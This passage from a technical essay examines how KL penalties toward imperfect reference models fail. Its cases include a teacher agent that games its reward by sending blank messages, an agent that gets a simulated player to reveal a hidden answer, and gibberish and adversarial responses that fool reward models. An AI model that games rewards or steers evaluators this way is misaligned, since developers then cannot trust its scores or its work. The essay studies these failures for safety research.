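|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10-nat agents | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Mixtral against 20-nat agents | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

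The 95% margins range from 2.2 to 5.1 points, consistent with about 300 pairs per comparison. They reflect the choice of transcripts but not the differences between training runs, and only three runs per budget remained after the discard. GPT-3.5-turbo was already a dated judge in 2024, but distinguishing a conversation from a row of blank lines doesn't require a strong judge. The table is good evidence that more optimization made the teacher worse and its behavior simpler, but it doesn't compare any of the agents with a human teacher.

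### How far is the silent teacher from a human one?

The authors rely on an argument to compare the agent's divergence from people with its divergence from Mixtral. The architecture keeps the 10-nat agent within 10 nats of Mixtral. If people do something in fewer than one in e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 conversations, a policy that always does it diverges from people by more than 10 nats. The authors find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you," so they guess that the agent is more than 10 nats from whatever process generated the data, and therefore further from that process than from Mixtral.

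The arithmetic is right, and the design of the policy limits the divergence from Mixtral. The human rate, however, is an assumption. Supporting it with data would take about 66,000 independent teaching conversations with no such silence, and the paper reports no counts.

In the paper, this rate refers to the process that generated the training data, which for Mixtral includes much besides real lessons. If worksheets and templates with blanks after the speaker labels are common enough, Mixtral's estimate is accurate for its data but not for teachers. This would undermine the guess as the paper states it, but not the claim that the agent behaves unlike a human teacher.

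As with other repeated text, the first few blank messages may account for most of the improbability of a human behaving this way. It would be strange for a teacher to ignore an apologetic student, but once the student has also gone quiet, a human teacher might have little to say.

The bound also assumes that the agent is always silent. The 10-nat agents were silent only part of the time, which can weaken the bound a great deal. If a policy does something in half of its conversations and people do it in one in 22,026, the guaranteed divergence from people is only 4.3 nats. For the guarantee to reach 10 nats, the human rate would have to be below about one in two billion. If the policy did it in 90% of conversations, a human rate of one in 96,000 would be low enough.

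How much this matters depends on how the silence is distributed. If half of the conversations are entirely silent and the other half are normal, the figures above apply. If the teacher's side of every conversation has several blank replies, the full bound applies to that milder behavior, because the agent does it every time. People presumably leave several replies blank more often than they stay completely silent, but one in 22,000 might still be too high an estimate.

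The 20-nat agents fit the description of a silent teacher much better, but the same argument holds for them only if fewer than one human teacher in 485 million (about e²⁰) behaves this way. The argument is easier to make for the agents with the smaller budget, but their silence was unreliable.

A different calculation supports the paper's argument. Suppose a person who has just sent a blank message would send another one half the time. Twenty more in a row would then add 13.9 nats, however rare the first blank is. If the person would send another 90% of the time, they would add only 2.1 nats. Half seems more realistic for a teacher whose student has spoken, but this is again a guess about people.

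Suppose the paper is right that the agents are much further from people than from Mixtral. An accurate human model still might not have prevented the silence, because a budget also lets an agent amplify things people rarely do. Even if people kept such a silence in only one conversation in a trillion, the budget formula would allow it in 39% of conversations with 10 nats and 74% with 20. An accurate reference policy with too large a budget could therefore also produce the partial silence of the 10-nat agents. Mixtral's error can be the main cause only if sustained silence is extremely rare among human teachers, which it may well be.

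Sampling conversations in which Mixtral writes both parts would take little compute and could at least show how often Mixtral itself produces the behavior. If an agent with a KL divergence of 10 nats from Mixtral shows a behavior in every conversation, that behavior must have a probability of at least 1 in 22,026 under Mixtral, so a few hundred thousand ordinary samples should contain it several times.

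The authors call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that Mixtral and their training process were both too weak to validate their theory directly. Their theorem on novel situations concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. They prove that when something simple happens for the first time, the imitator leaves enough probability on near-optimal behavior for an agent to switch to it within a modest budget, however much human data the imitator has seen. The experiment reproduces the switch to a simple behavior within a small budget, but the authors say it doesn't verify another step in their argument, that behavior earning nearly the maximum reward is simple because it is optimal.

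### The student is a language model too

The simulated student may also be partly to blame, along with the reward, the reference policy and the size of the KL budget. The exploit depends on the student going quiet, but a real student who got a blank message would probably ask whether the teacher was still there. The KL budget restricts only the teacher's tokens, so nothing penalizes the agent for steering the simulated student into text that no real student would write.

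The sampling temperatures made the student easier to steer. Cohen's group used temperature 1 for the teacher's reference probabilities, which leaves them unchanged, and temperature 0.05 for the student. The lower temperature raises each token's probability to the twentieth power before rescaling, so a token that is twice as likely as another becomes about a million times as likely. The student therefore nearly always gives its most probable reply. Once a few blank lines have made another blank the most probable reply, the student will almost never break the pattern, whereas at temperature 1 it would sometimes write something and give the conversation a chance to recover.

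Later work on simulated users supports this. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a way of generating practice tasks for AI agents and includes a test in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned to serve users played by another language model. The agent's reward rose faster and higher with the simulated user at temperature 0.1 than at temperature 1. But its performance got worse when other models played the user, while the agent trained with the more varied user at temperature 1 maintained its performance. The low-temperature agent had learned phrasings that drew hints or favorable responses from one particular simulator, and the student in the teacher experiment was even more predictable than that simulator.

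Simulators can also fail without this kind of repetition. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) reports a manual check of 200 successful episodes from text games that a language model ran. In three of them, the agent had won through an error in the simulation. In one game, the agent had to guess a city from clues but asked for the answer instead, and the simulated player revealed it despite explicit instructions never to do so. A second model meant to filter out false successes missed it. At 1.5% of successes, this is a minor problem, but those agents weren't under pressure to find one exploit and repeat it for a whole episode.

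Using Mixtral for both roles also makes its errors in the two roles correlated. If Mixtral gives blank lines too much probability after a teacher's label, it likely does the same after a student's, so the agent can write blank lines with little penalty and the student will tend to reply with more of them. Rerunning the experiment with a different model as the student, or with Mixtral at temperature 1, would show how much of the agent's silence depends on this correlation. Neither change would make Mixtral a better model of a teacher. If the agent still went silent, the case against the reference policy would be much stronger.

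### Objections and later work

Readers who discussed the paper online mostly argued about the general strategy of staying close to human behavior. One objected that it works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people can't, and that designers then need a more direct definition of good and bad outcomes. Another replied that if past rewards are a guide to future ones, past behavior may be an equally good guide to what is normal, so imitation isn't obviously more limited than reward. The first reader answered that reward generalizes further, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if no person would have tried the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and they aim for performance that is decently superhuman without being catastrophic. The dispute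 has little bearing on the teacher in the experiment, since people already know how to answer an apologetic student.

In a more technical reply, a commenter compared the result to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier badly wrong. Defenses that process an image at several scales can help against these, so the commenter wondered whether the KL penalty should also apply to a high-level summary of the text. A summary such as "The teacher ignored the student throughout" looks much odder than any single blank line.

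Summarizing can only discard information, so summaries of the agent's conversations can't diverge from summaries of Mixtral's by more than the conversations themselves do. If the agent's conversations are within 10 nats of Mixtral's, the summaries are too, at every level. The proposal could therefore help only if a separate model, with different errors, estimated how often people's conversations have such summaries. The commenter saw part of the problem, noting that a penalty toward the true human policy would cover all scales automatically but that nobody can compute it.

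There doesn't appear to be a published replication of the teacher experiment, although the code is public and all seven runs took about 25 days on two A100 graphics processors. The closest independent evidence is weak. Liao and colleagues trained spatial-reasoning models that were supposed to write down observations before answering, but some outputs left the thinking section empty and gave only an answer. These outputs were still formatted correctly, so they could earn a high reward. When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs just contained extra pairs of empty tags. Here too, a model trained with a KL penalty earned reward by leaving something blank, but a coefficient as small as 0.0001 would have allowed almost any behavior, and the researchers didn't measure how likely the blanks were under the reference policy.

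*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with the original, drops the KL constraint and instead makes the agent wary of novelty. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, an untried scheme offers the agent little gain and risks a large loss. With L = 100 and a steady reward of 0.9, even a scheme that might raise the reward to 1 isn't worth trying if the agent sees more than about a 0.1% chance of ending up at −100. When the agent's expected future reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

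They prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time, while calling on mentors less and less often. They also prove that the optimizing part of the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has already done so. A teacher sending a blank message is a natural candidate for such an event. The guarantee doesn't depend on how much probability an imitation model gives to silence, because the agent isn't kept close to such a model. But the agent in the proofs is a version of AIXI, an idealized reasoner that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. No computer can run it, so the theorems don't yet provide a teacher that could be used in the Mixtral experiment.

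## Strange strings that the human model rates as likely

Empty replies, copies and loops are simple enough to guess in advance. An optimizer might also find stranger text that earns a high reward and is fairly likely under the reference policy q, even though no person would write it. "Adversarial string" below means text of this kind.

Ordinary gibberish doesn't qualify, because q gives it a low probability and so a large penalty. If a model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token would add ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats to the penalty, and a fixed string of twenty random tokens would add 216. Real models concentrate on a few plausible tokens, so a random one usually adds more than that. At λ = 0.1, the string would have to score more than 21 points above ordinary text to be worth producing every time. A hard limit of ten nats would still let the policy produce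 it in about 5% of replies.

A cheap string needs structure that q treats as human writing, such as common phrases in a combination that people avoid.

### Image models that prefer unfamiliar images

The best-known evidence that likelihood models overrate unfamiliar inputs comes from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per color value and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 color values, so Glow gave the house numbers an average log-likelihood about 2,300 nats higher than the new CIFAR-10 photographs.

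Two other types of model behaved the same way, including PixelCNN, which generates an image one element at a time, much as a language model generates text. The reverse did not happen when Glow was trained on house numbers, as it did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the effect appears particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images that diffusion models, a newer type, rate as most likely. The search found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons.

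Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihood of unfamiliar images to the single-peaked distribution from which many image models start. They lowered that likelihood by using a distribution with several peaks. Other work points to local pixel patterns that unfamiliar images share with the training set. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the fundamental cause as unresolved. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that the problem seldom occurs in tabular data.

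### A likely output can still be expensive

The CIFAR-10 model never produced anything like a house number when Nalisnick's group sampled from it. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposed that such images are likely but not typical. An output is typical of a model if its log-probability is close to the average for the model's own samples.

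Their example is a Gaussian centered on a uniformly gray image. The gray image has the highest density, but with 3,072 dimensions nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. They therefore tested whether images were too likely as well as too unlikely. The test caught several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied greatly between types of model.

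The KL penalty also distinguishes likely outputs from typical ones. It equals

KL(π||q) = −E_π[ln q] − H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Suppose a policy copies the gray-centered Gaussian but halves its standard deviation. Its images are then about 1,150 nats likelier under q on average, yet the policy is 977 nats away from q, because it has lost so much variety. A test that looked only at likelihood would approve of these images.

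The same formula gives a rough estimate of the divergence for the house-number photographs. A second Glow model, trained on SVHN, needed 2.06 bits per color value for these photographs, so their entropy can't be much higher. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.39 bits for the same photographs. A policy that reproduced them would therefore diverge from the CIFAR-10 model by at least roughly 700 nats per image, even though that model rates them as more likely than its own training data.

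A policy that produced whichever digit-like images q favors could have a smaller KL divergence from q, since the divergence required depends on the total probability of those images under q. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that this total is negligible. They consider a mixture with a broad main part and a small, very thin part far away. If the second part is thin enough, the density at its center can be ten times that of the main part, whether it holds one ten-thousandth of the probability or one billionth. A policy that always sampled from the thin part would need a divergence of at least 9.2 nats in the first case and 20.7 in the second. We can't tell from the density alone which case applies, and finding no house numbers in a thousand samples from q would suggest only that producing them every time requires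 more than about 5.8 nats.

Text is simpler in one respect, because a language model gives each string a probability instead of a density. But a string can be far likelier than typical text and still be too improbable to produce every time within the budget. The Llama test sentences that Vieira's group used averaged 161.5 bits, or 112 nats, of surprisal. A strange string at 60 nats would be far likelier than those sentences, but producing it every time would still far exceed a ten-nat budget.

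In text, the closest counterpart to the image results is the artificial-language experiment by LeBrun and colleagues, in which small models overestimated the probability of scrambled sentences. The models did not overestimate the probability of the language's most common sentences in the same way.

### Text optimized to look fluent

Interpretability researchers have searched for strange text that a language model rates as likely. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, looked for 12-token inputs that strongly activate a chosen part of Pythia-12B, an open language model. They scored each input by how strongly it activated that part, minus a penalty for text to which Pythia assigned low probability. At each step, the search used gradients to shortlist single-token replacements, tested some of them, and kept the best string for each of eight penalty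 strengths.

The table shows some of the strings found for one neuron, which responded to phrases such as "for example". Activation plays the role of the reward, and the last column shows the divergence needed to produce that string every time if Pythia were the reference policy.

| String | Activation | Nats per token | KL price, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 42 |
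| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 | 46 |
| "appellees were each individually operated - example fo ple," | 8.45 | 6.96 | 84 |
| "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example," | 10.16 | 8.16 | 98 |

Ordinary 12-token passages from the Pile, a large text collection, average 3.7 nats per token, or 44 in total. The second string is about as likely, although "ie example, if" is an odd phrase. The search found strings at about 4 nats per token with activations 1 to 1.5 points higher than the best examples in 500 million tokens of the Pile. This is good evidence that text can be odd, high-scoring and likely at once.

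The most extreme results are much less likely under the human model. The strongest activation in the table comes from near-gibberish with a negative log-probability of 98 nats. One string found for another neuron averaged about 12 nats per token, about as unlikely as random text. Kwa's group searched without a fluency term, and the string they found for a reward model was similarly unlikely.

In a broader test, Thompson's group searched for inputs that pushed the model's internal state in 350 random directions. Optimization beat a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text when the strings didn't have to be fluent. When they allowed only strings below 6 nats per token, the scan did slightly better, so for most targets the likelihood constraint removed the advantage of strange strings.

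Even the fluent strings would be poor exploits if the reward favored only the exact wording. Under a limit of ten nats, a policy could produce the second string in about 23% of its outputs. If variations also earn the reward, the number of nats required falls by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of equally likely strings that earn it. Reducing the requirement from 46 nats to ten would take about four quadrillion such strings.

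The policy can incur a smaller penalty by adding a short odd phrase to an otherwise normal answer. If q continues normally after the phrase, only the phrase adds to the penalty. Three tokens at 3.8 nats each would add 11.4 nats, however long the answer is.

### Gibberish that reward models prefer

These strings activated neurons, but an exploit has to raise the reward. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can strongly prefer nonsense. They had a language model write replies, replaced every token according to a fixed random scrambling of the vocabulary, and gave the result to a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise the score.

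The final gibberish averaged 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens. All 800 test responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The low score for random tokens shows that the optimizer found one of the reward model's specific weaknesses, rather than a general tendency to score nonsense highly.

This search ran without a KL penalty, so it doesn't show that the gibberish's reward would outweigh one. At λ = 0.1, the gain of 26.3 points over GPT-5's answers would offset 263 nats, enough for about 24 random tokens. The responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and in a related version of the attack, cutting the responses to 1,792 tokens reduced the score from above 30 to about 7. The gibberish repeats itself a lot, which would raise its probability under q, but it also mixes fragments of code and several languages.

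At DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, the same gain would offset 26,300 nats. At 12 nats each, 2,048 random tokens would total only 24,576 nats, so a penalty this weak might not stop even ordinary gibberish, though reward rescaling again makes the comparison rough.

Short exploits look more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a phrase such as "Solution", or just a colon, led language models acting as judges to give high scores regardless of the answer's quality. If q placed such a colon in one of every thousand replies, a policy could include it in every reply with a KL divergence from q of 6.9 nats. People type stray colons too, so that figure alone wouldn't prove an error in q.

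### Affordable but never sampled

A KL budget limits every optimizer, but reinforcement learning has a further limitation. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* explains that the usual algorithms directly change a string's probability only when they sample that string. Otherwise, its probability changes only through training on other strings.

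If a string has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under q, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from q. Ziegler's group drew two million samples in one of its runs. If the probability stayed at 10⁻⁹ throughout a run of that length, the chance of sampling the string even once would be 0.2%, so it might never turn up even if its reward would outweigh the KL penalty. For a string with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the divergence is 13.8 nats and the chance of sampling it at least once is 86%.

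Gradient search can find strings that sampling would almost never produce. The string "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ under Pythia, so sampling would take about 10²⁰ tries on average to produce it. Thompson and colleagues made 60 runs for that neuron and tried 76,800 candidates per run, or 4.6 million in all. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of gradient search, because many other strings would also have activated the neuron, and sampling could have found one of those first.

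Reinforcement learning can find a string that is very rare under q if partial versions of the string already earn more reward. Suppose the string combines nine quirks, each of which appears in a tenth of the outputs that have all the earlier ones. The full string has probability 10⁻⁹ under q, but about 51 outputs in a batch of 512 have the first quirk. If that quirk raises the reward, training makes it common, and the second quirk then appears often enough to be learned. If the reward stays flat until all nine are present, it does not make the earlier quirks more common, and training is unlikely to find the string.

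Zhang's search had a helpful starting point because the scrambling turned the model's ordinary writing into gibberish, and about 1% of responses beat the GPT-5 answer before any training. A policy that starts as a copy of q writes normal text, so it would rarely produce anything similar.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary over-optimization with a deliberate search for bad responses that score highly. They trained an adversary, starting from an eight-billion-parameter chat model, to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very poorly. Human judges confirmed that the adversary had found a bad response with a high score in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases against three leading reward models. The rates were 20%, 24% and 18% for a policy trained on the ordinary reward for three times the best number of steps.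 The over-optimized policy's responses were often good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

The adversary found a different weakness in each reward model. One gave too high a score to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Repeating the prompt is the most plausible exploit of q's errors, since in earlier tests it was among the most probable outputs of some language models. People often write without punctuation. A long stretch of gibberish would have a low probability under q unless it had some predictable structure.

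All of this text came from sampling, so reinforcement learning can reach strange outputs when the reward favors them. But the adversary had more guidance than a normal policy gets, because the second reward model gave it a signal when a response was bad. Bukharin and colleagues also judged how unusual a response was by how much the reward models disagreed about it, which doesn't measure its probability under q.

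Direct evidence for language-model training is therefore limited. Experiments have shown separately that reward models overrate some gibberish, that small language models overrate ill-formed text, and that optimization can find likely but odd strings. None of them trained a policy under a KL penalty and showed it settling on a strange string that both the reward and the reference overrated. Cohen's silent teacher is the closest example, but it produced blank lines, which are hardly strange.

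Reinforcement learning can also leave bad strings in place because it rarely samples them. The paper on undesirable outputs includes a small test in which a model completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress because the words had become too rare to sample. The researchers then trained a second model to find low-reward completions and lowered the probability of those it found. This reduced the total much further, with almost no effect on average reward. A string that scores badly now can therefore keep a low probability and become a problem if the reward later changes.

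### Estimating the probability of very rare outputs

Multiplying the probabilities of a known string's tokens gives the probability of that string. The total probability ε of a whole kind of string is harder to estimate, because a sample of n outputs will almost always contain no examples if ε is far below 1/n.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from another distribution g that produces the rare outputs more often, and then correcting for the difference:

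ε = E_g[ 1(y is of this kind) · q(y)/g(y) ],

where the first factor is 1 for outputs of the relevant kind and 0 for others. If g produces them half the time, a few thousand samples can be enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹, provided that g covers all the important examples.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on a related problem. They fed random inputs to language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured with 4.3 billion samples per model and type of input. Importance sampling did best among the estimation methods, each of which could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find even one occurrence in most cases.

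One of their search distributions multiplies the original probability by exp(score/T), which has the same form as the penalized optimum q(y)·exp(r(y)/λ). A policy π trained with a KL penalty can therefore serve as g. Developers could reward π for producing a suspicious kind of text, then reweight its outputs by q/π to estimate how common that text is under q.

This works only if the search finds examples. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require an example. They split each activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this method tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities because the parts aren't independent.

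Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. The method keeps the activations that pass each step, makes varied copies of them, and multiplies the pass rates. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The recombination method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, which is probably the right standard for a safety check.

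These tests use tiny models, random inputs and a single output token, so they are far from measuring the total probability of strange replies under a modern reference policy. Parulekar and Liu also report that for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no example and returns zero. Relying on such an estimate is dangerous because a probability of zero would mean that no finite KL budget allows the behavior, when the search may have missed it.

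## Continuous actions: driving, robots and games

A policy that controls a car or a robot arm outputs continuous values, such as a steering angle, instead of tokens. Many controllers model these actions with a Gaussian, which has a single peak and so poorly describes people who solve the same problem in different ways.

### An obstacle with two ways around it

Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left, with steering values near −1, and half pass it on the right, with values near +1. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.1, and almost nobody drives straight ahead, at 0. Maximum-likelihood training fits a Gaussian by matching the mean and variance of the data, which here are 0 and 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, so the fitted curve peaks at 0, where the obstacle is.

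For two Gaussians with means μ and spreads σ, the divergence is

KL(π||q) = ln(σ_q/σ_π) + (σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_q)²)/(2σ_q²) − ½.

For a policy that drives straight with a spread of 0.1, the three terms are 2.31, 0.005 and −0.5, so the policy is 1.81 nats from the fitted model. For a policy that steers right, the middle term rises to 0.5 and the total to 2.31. The real drivers' actions follow a mixture of two Gaussians. The divergence from a mixture has no such simple formula, so the values in the last column below come from numerical integration.

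| Policy | Nats from the fitted bell curve | Nats from real drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight at the obstacle | 1.81 | 42.7 |
| Steers right | 2.31 | 0.69 |

The 0.69 is ln 2, because people steer right half the time and the policy always does. At λ = 0.1, driving straight is the better policy under the fitted model unless steering right earns at least 0.05 points more. Under an accurate model, driving straight would have to earn 4.2 points more than steering right to be better.

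This is a much cruder error than a language model's leak of one in ten thousand. The fitted curve puts 38% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, where people steer about three times in ten million. Anyone who watched samples from it would notice the error, which also raises the training loss to 1.61 nats per action above the minimum. But no other single bell curve has a lower loss. One centered on +1 with a spread of 0.1 would be 99 nats above the minimum, because it gives left turns almost no probability. More data wouldn't help, because the error comes from using a single bell curve.

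### When nobody in the data has crashed

A reward that subtracts one point for a crash would outweigh a difference of 0.05, so the averaging error is mainly dangerous when the reward doesn't account for the obstacle. That can easily happen in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out. It has to estimate the total reward that will follow each action, and its estimates are unreliable for actions that the recordings don't contain. If nobody in the data drove straight at the obstacle, the estimate for doing so may be far too high. The penalty is meant to keep the policy away from such actions, but in this example it pushes the policy toward them.

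Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) tested penalties of this kind in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* and called the imitation model a "cloned policy". A single bell curve probably suited their tests, because each dataset came from one partly trained controller with added noise.

Human demonstrations, or recordings from several controllers, are harder to model. In *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022) call the two-peaked case extreme but not uncommon. They attribute the weak results of methods that penalize divergence largely to inaccurate behavior models. Two established methods, BCQ and BEAR, first clone the recorded behavior and then keep the policy close to the clone. They used a small test with two-dimensional actions to illustrate how an inaccurate clone can make such methods go wrong.

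The averaging can also happen with a perfect behavior model h, if the policy π is a single bell curve and the penalty is KL(h||π) instead of KL(π||h). KL(h||π) is an average over what people do, so it is very large for a policy that gives almost no probability to half of their actions. In the obstacle example, the penalty is 99 nats for steering right and 49 for driving straight. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes TD3+BC and two other widely used methods, AWAC and IQL, as fitting single-peaked policies with this direction of KL.

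TD3+BC penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) note in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this amounts to a KL penalty with Gaussians. For the two groups of drivers, the squared distance averages 1.01 if the policy goes straight and 2.01 if it steers right.

A different measure of distance may not help. *BRAC+* (2021) describes the same failure with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples from two distributions. On two-peaked data, the Gaussian policy that minimizes this discrepancy is centered near zero, where there is little data. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) instead uses KL(π||q), which lets a policy settle on one peak. That solves the obstacle problem if q has two peaks, but if q is the fitted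 bell curve, driving straight still has the lower penalty, as in the first column of the table.

### What a richer behavior model changes

A mixture of two Gaussians can match the drivers exactly, which would bring the penalties to 42.7 and 0.69 nats. A real fit will be less exact. Suppose 99% of the model's probability matches people and the other 1% is still spread out like the original bell curve. The penalty for driving straight is then ln 100 + 1.81 ≈ 6.4 nats, which is much better than 1.81 but still 36 nats below the 42.7 of an exact match. The richer model removes the averaging error, but it still gives a little probability to actions people don't take, as language models do.

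A flexible model can still fit the data poorly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared several models on artificial data with eight clusters. A conditional variational autoencoder, which can represent several peaks, covered the clusters but gave too much probability to the sparse areas between them. They also trained policies against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish real actions from generated ones. A Gaussian policy trained this way missed some of the clusters, while a policy that could take any shape captured all eight.

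People may act alike in most situations and choose different actions in only a few, so *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) defines the number of peaks separately for each state. Yang's group points out that when states are continuous, a dataset almost never contains the same state twice, so it has only one recorded action for each. A model has to infer from similar states whether people would choose different actions in a given state.

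Wang's group used a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. In their two-dimensional test, the model recovered the separate peaks. They also report better results than earlier methods on most tasks in D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, but those scores don't show how much of the gain came from avoiding averages.

Their method trains one diffusion model both to imitate the recordings and to choose actions with high estimated value, so it has no separate reference policy whose errors an optimizer could exploit. But the imitation loss is an average over recorded actions, so it only weakly penalizes a policy for sometimes taking actions that are absent from the recordings. If the loss behaved like an exact likelihood, a policy that copied people nine times out of ten and drove at the obstacle the tenth time would raise it by only 0.11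 nats, although that policy's KL(π||h) from people is 3.9 nats. An overestimated value for driving straight could therefore still lead the model to drive at the obstacle some of the time.

### False certainty away from the demonstrations

Averaging gives too much probability to actions between those that people choose. Rudner and colleagues found the opposite error in imitation models, a false certainty that causes the penalty to rule out good actions.

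The formula for two Gaussians shows why this is so harmful. The reference's variance σ_q² is in the denominator, so the penalty explodes as the variance shrinks. Take a policy with a spread of 0.1 whose mean is 0.5 away from the reference's mean:

| Spread of the reference | Divergence, nats | Pull on the policy's mean, nats per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

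The last column is the rate at which the penalty changes as the policy's mean moves, and it grows as 1/σ_q². At λ = 0.1, the penalty in the bottom row is 130 points. The policy has to follow the reference's prediction even when it is wrong, and the gradients become so large that training is unstable.

A neural network trained by maximum likelihood tends to produce this false certainty because its loss depends on its predictions for the demonstrated states and doesn't require high variance anywhere else. The researchers examined a task in which a simulated five-fingered hand has to unlatch and open a door, using 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. The network's predicted variance was fairly small along the demonstrations and fell to almost zero away from them, where it should have been largest. It kept falling as training continued.

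To test whether the small variance caused the problem, the researchers used a reference policy for simulated walking robots. Its average actions earned 60% of the best possible return. They kept those averages fixed and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients grew, and the robots learned more slowly or not at all. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

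Their solution was a Gaussian process, a model that predicts by comparing a new state with the demonstrated ones. Its variance starts at a fixed level and falls the more similar the new state is to those in the demonstrations. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the expert's actions near the demonstrations and weakens farther away, which lets the policy explore.

With this reference, the door-opening policy reached a steady 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the previous leading method, needed four times as many. Because this comparison involves two different algorithms, a second experiment is more informative. The researchers gave every reference the same average actions, taken from the Gaussian process, and changed only the variances. Policies trained with variances from neural networks succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With the Gaussian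 process's variances, success was close to 100%. Neither a lower limit of about 0.01 on the networks' variance nor averaging several networks had prevented the failure.

The method also needed very little data. On a task with a running robot, it worked as well with one demonstration as with 15. The extra computation was modest with 1,000 data points, increasing the time per training epoch from 12 seconds to 16. With 15,000 data points, an epoch took 47 seconds.

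These are strong results for demonstrations where the expert is roughly right and the reward is reliable. Success in the door task is unambiguous, so letting the policy explore freely posed little danger. With a faulty reward, the same loosening would make it easier for the policy to reach actions no person would take. In the top row of the table, moving half a unit away from the expert's prediction takes less than two nats, whether or not a person would do it. A Gaussian process also predicts a single bell curve for each state, so it wouldn't solve the obstacle problem.

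### Weak anchors in driving simulators

In self-play, copies of one policy share the road and learn from each other. They can become very good at avoiding collisions while driving in ways that human drivers wouldn't expect. Several groups therefore penalize the policy for diverging from a model of human driving, which they call an anchor.

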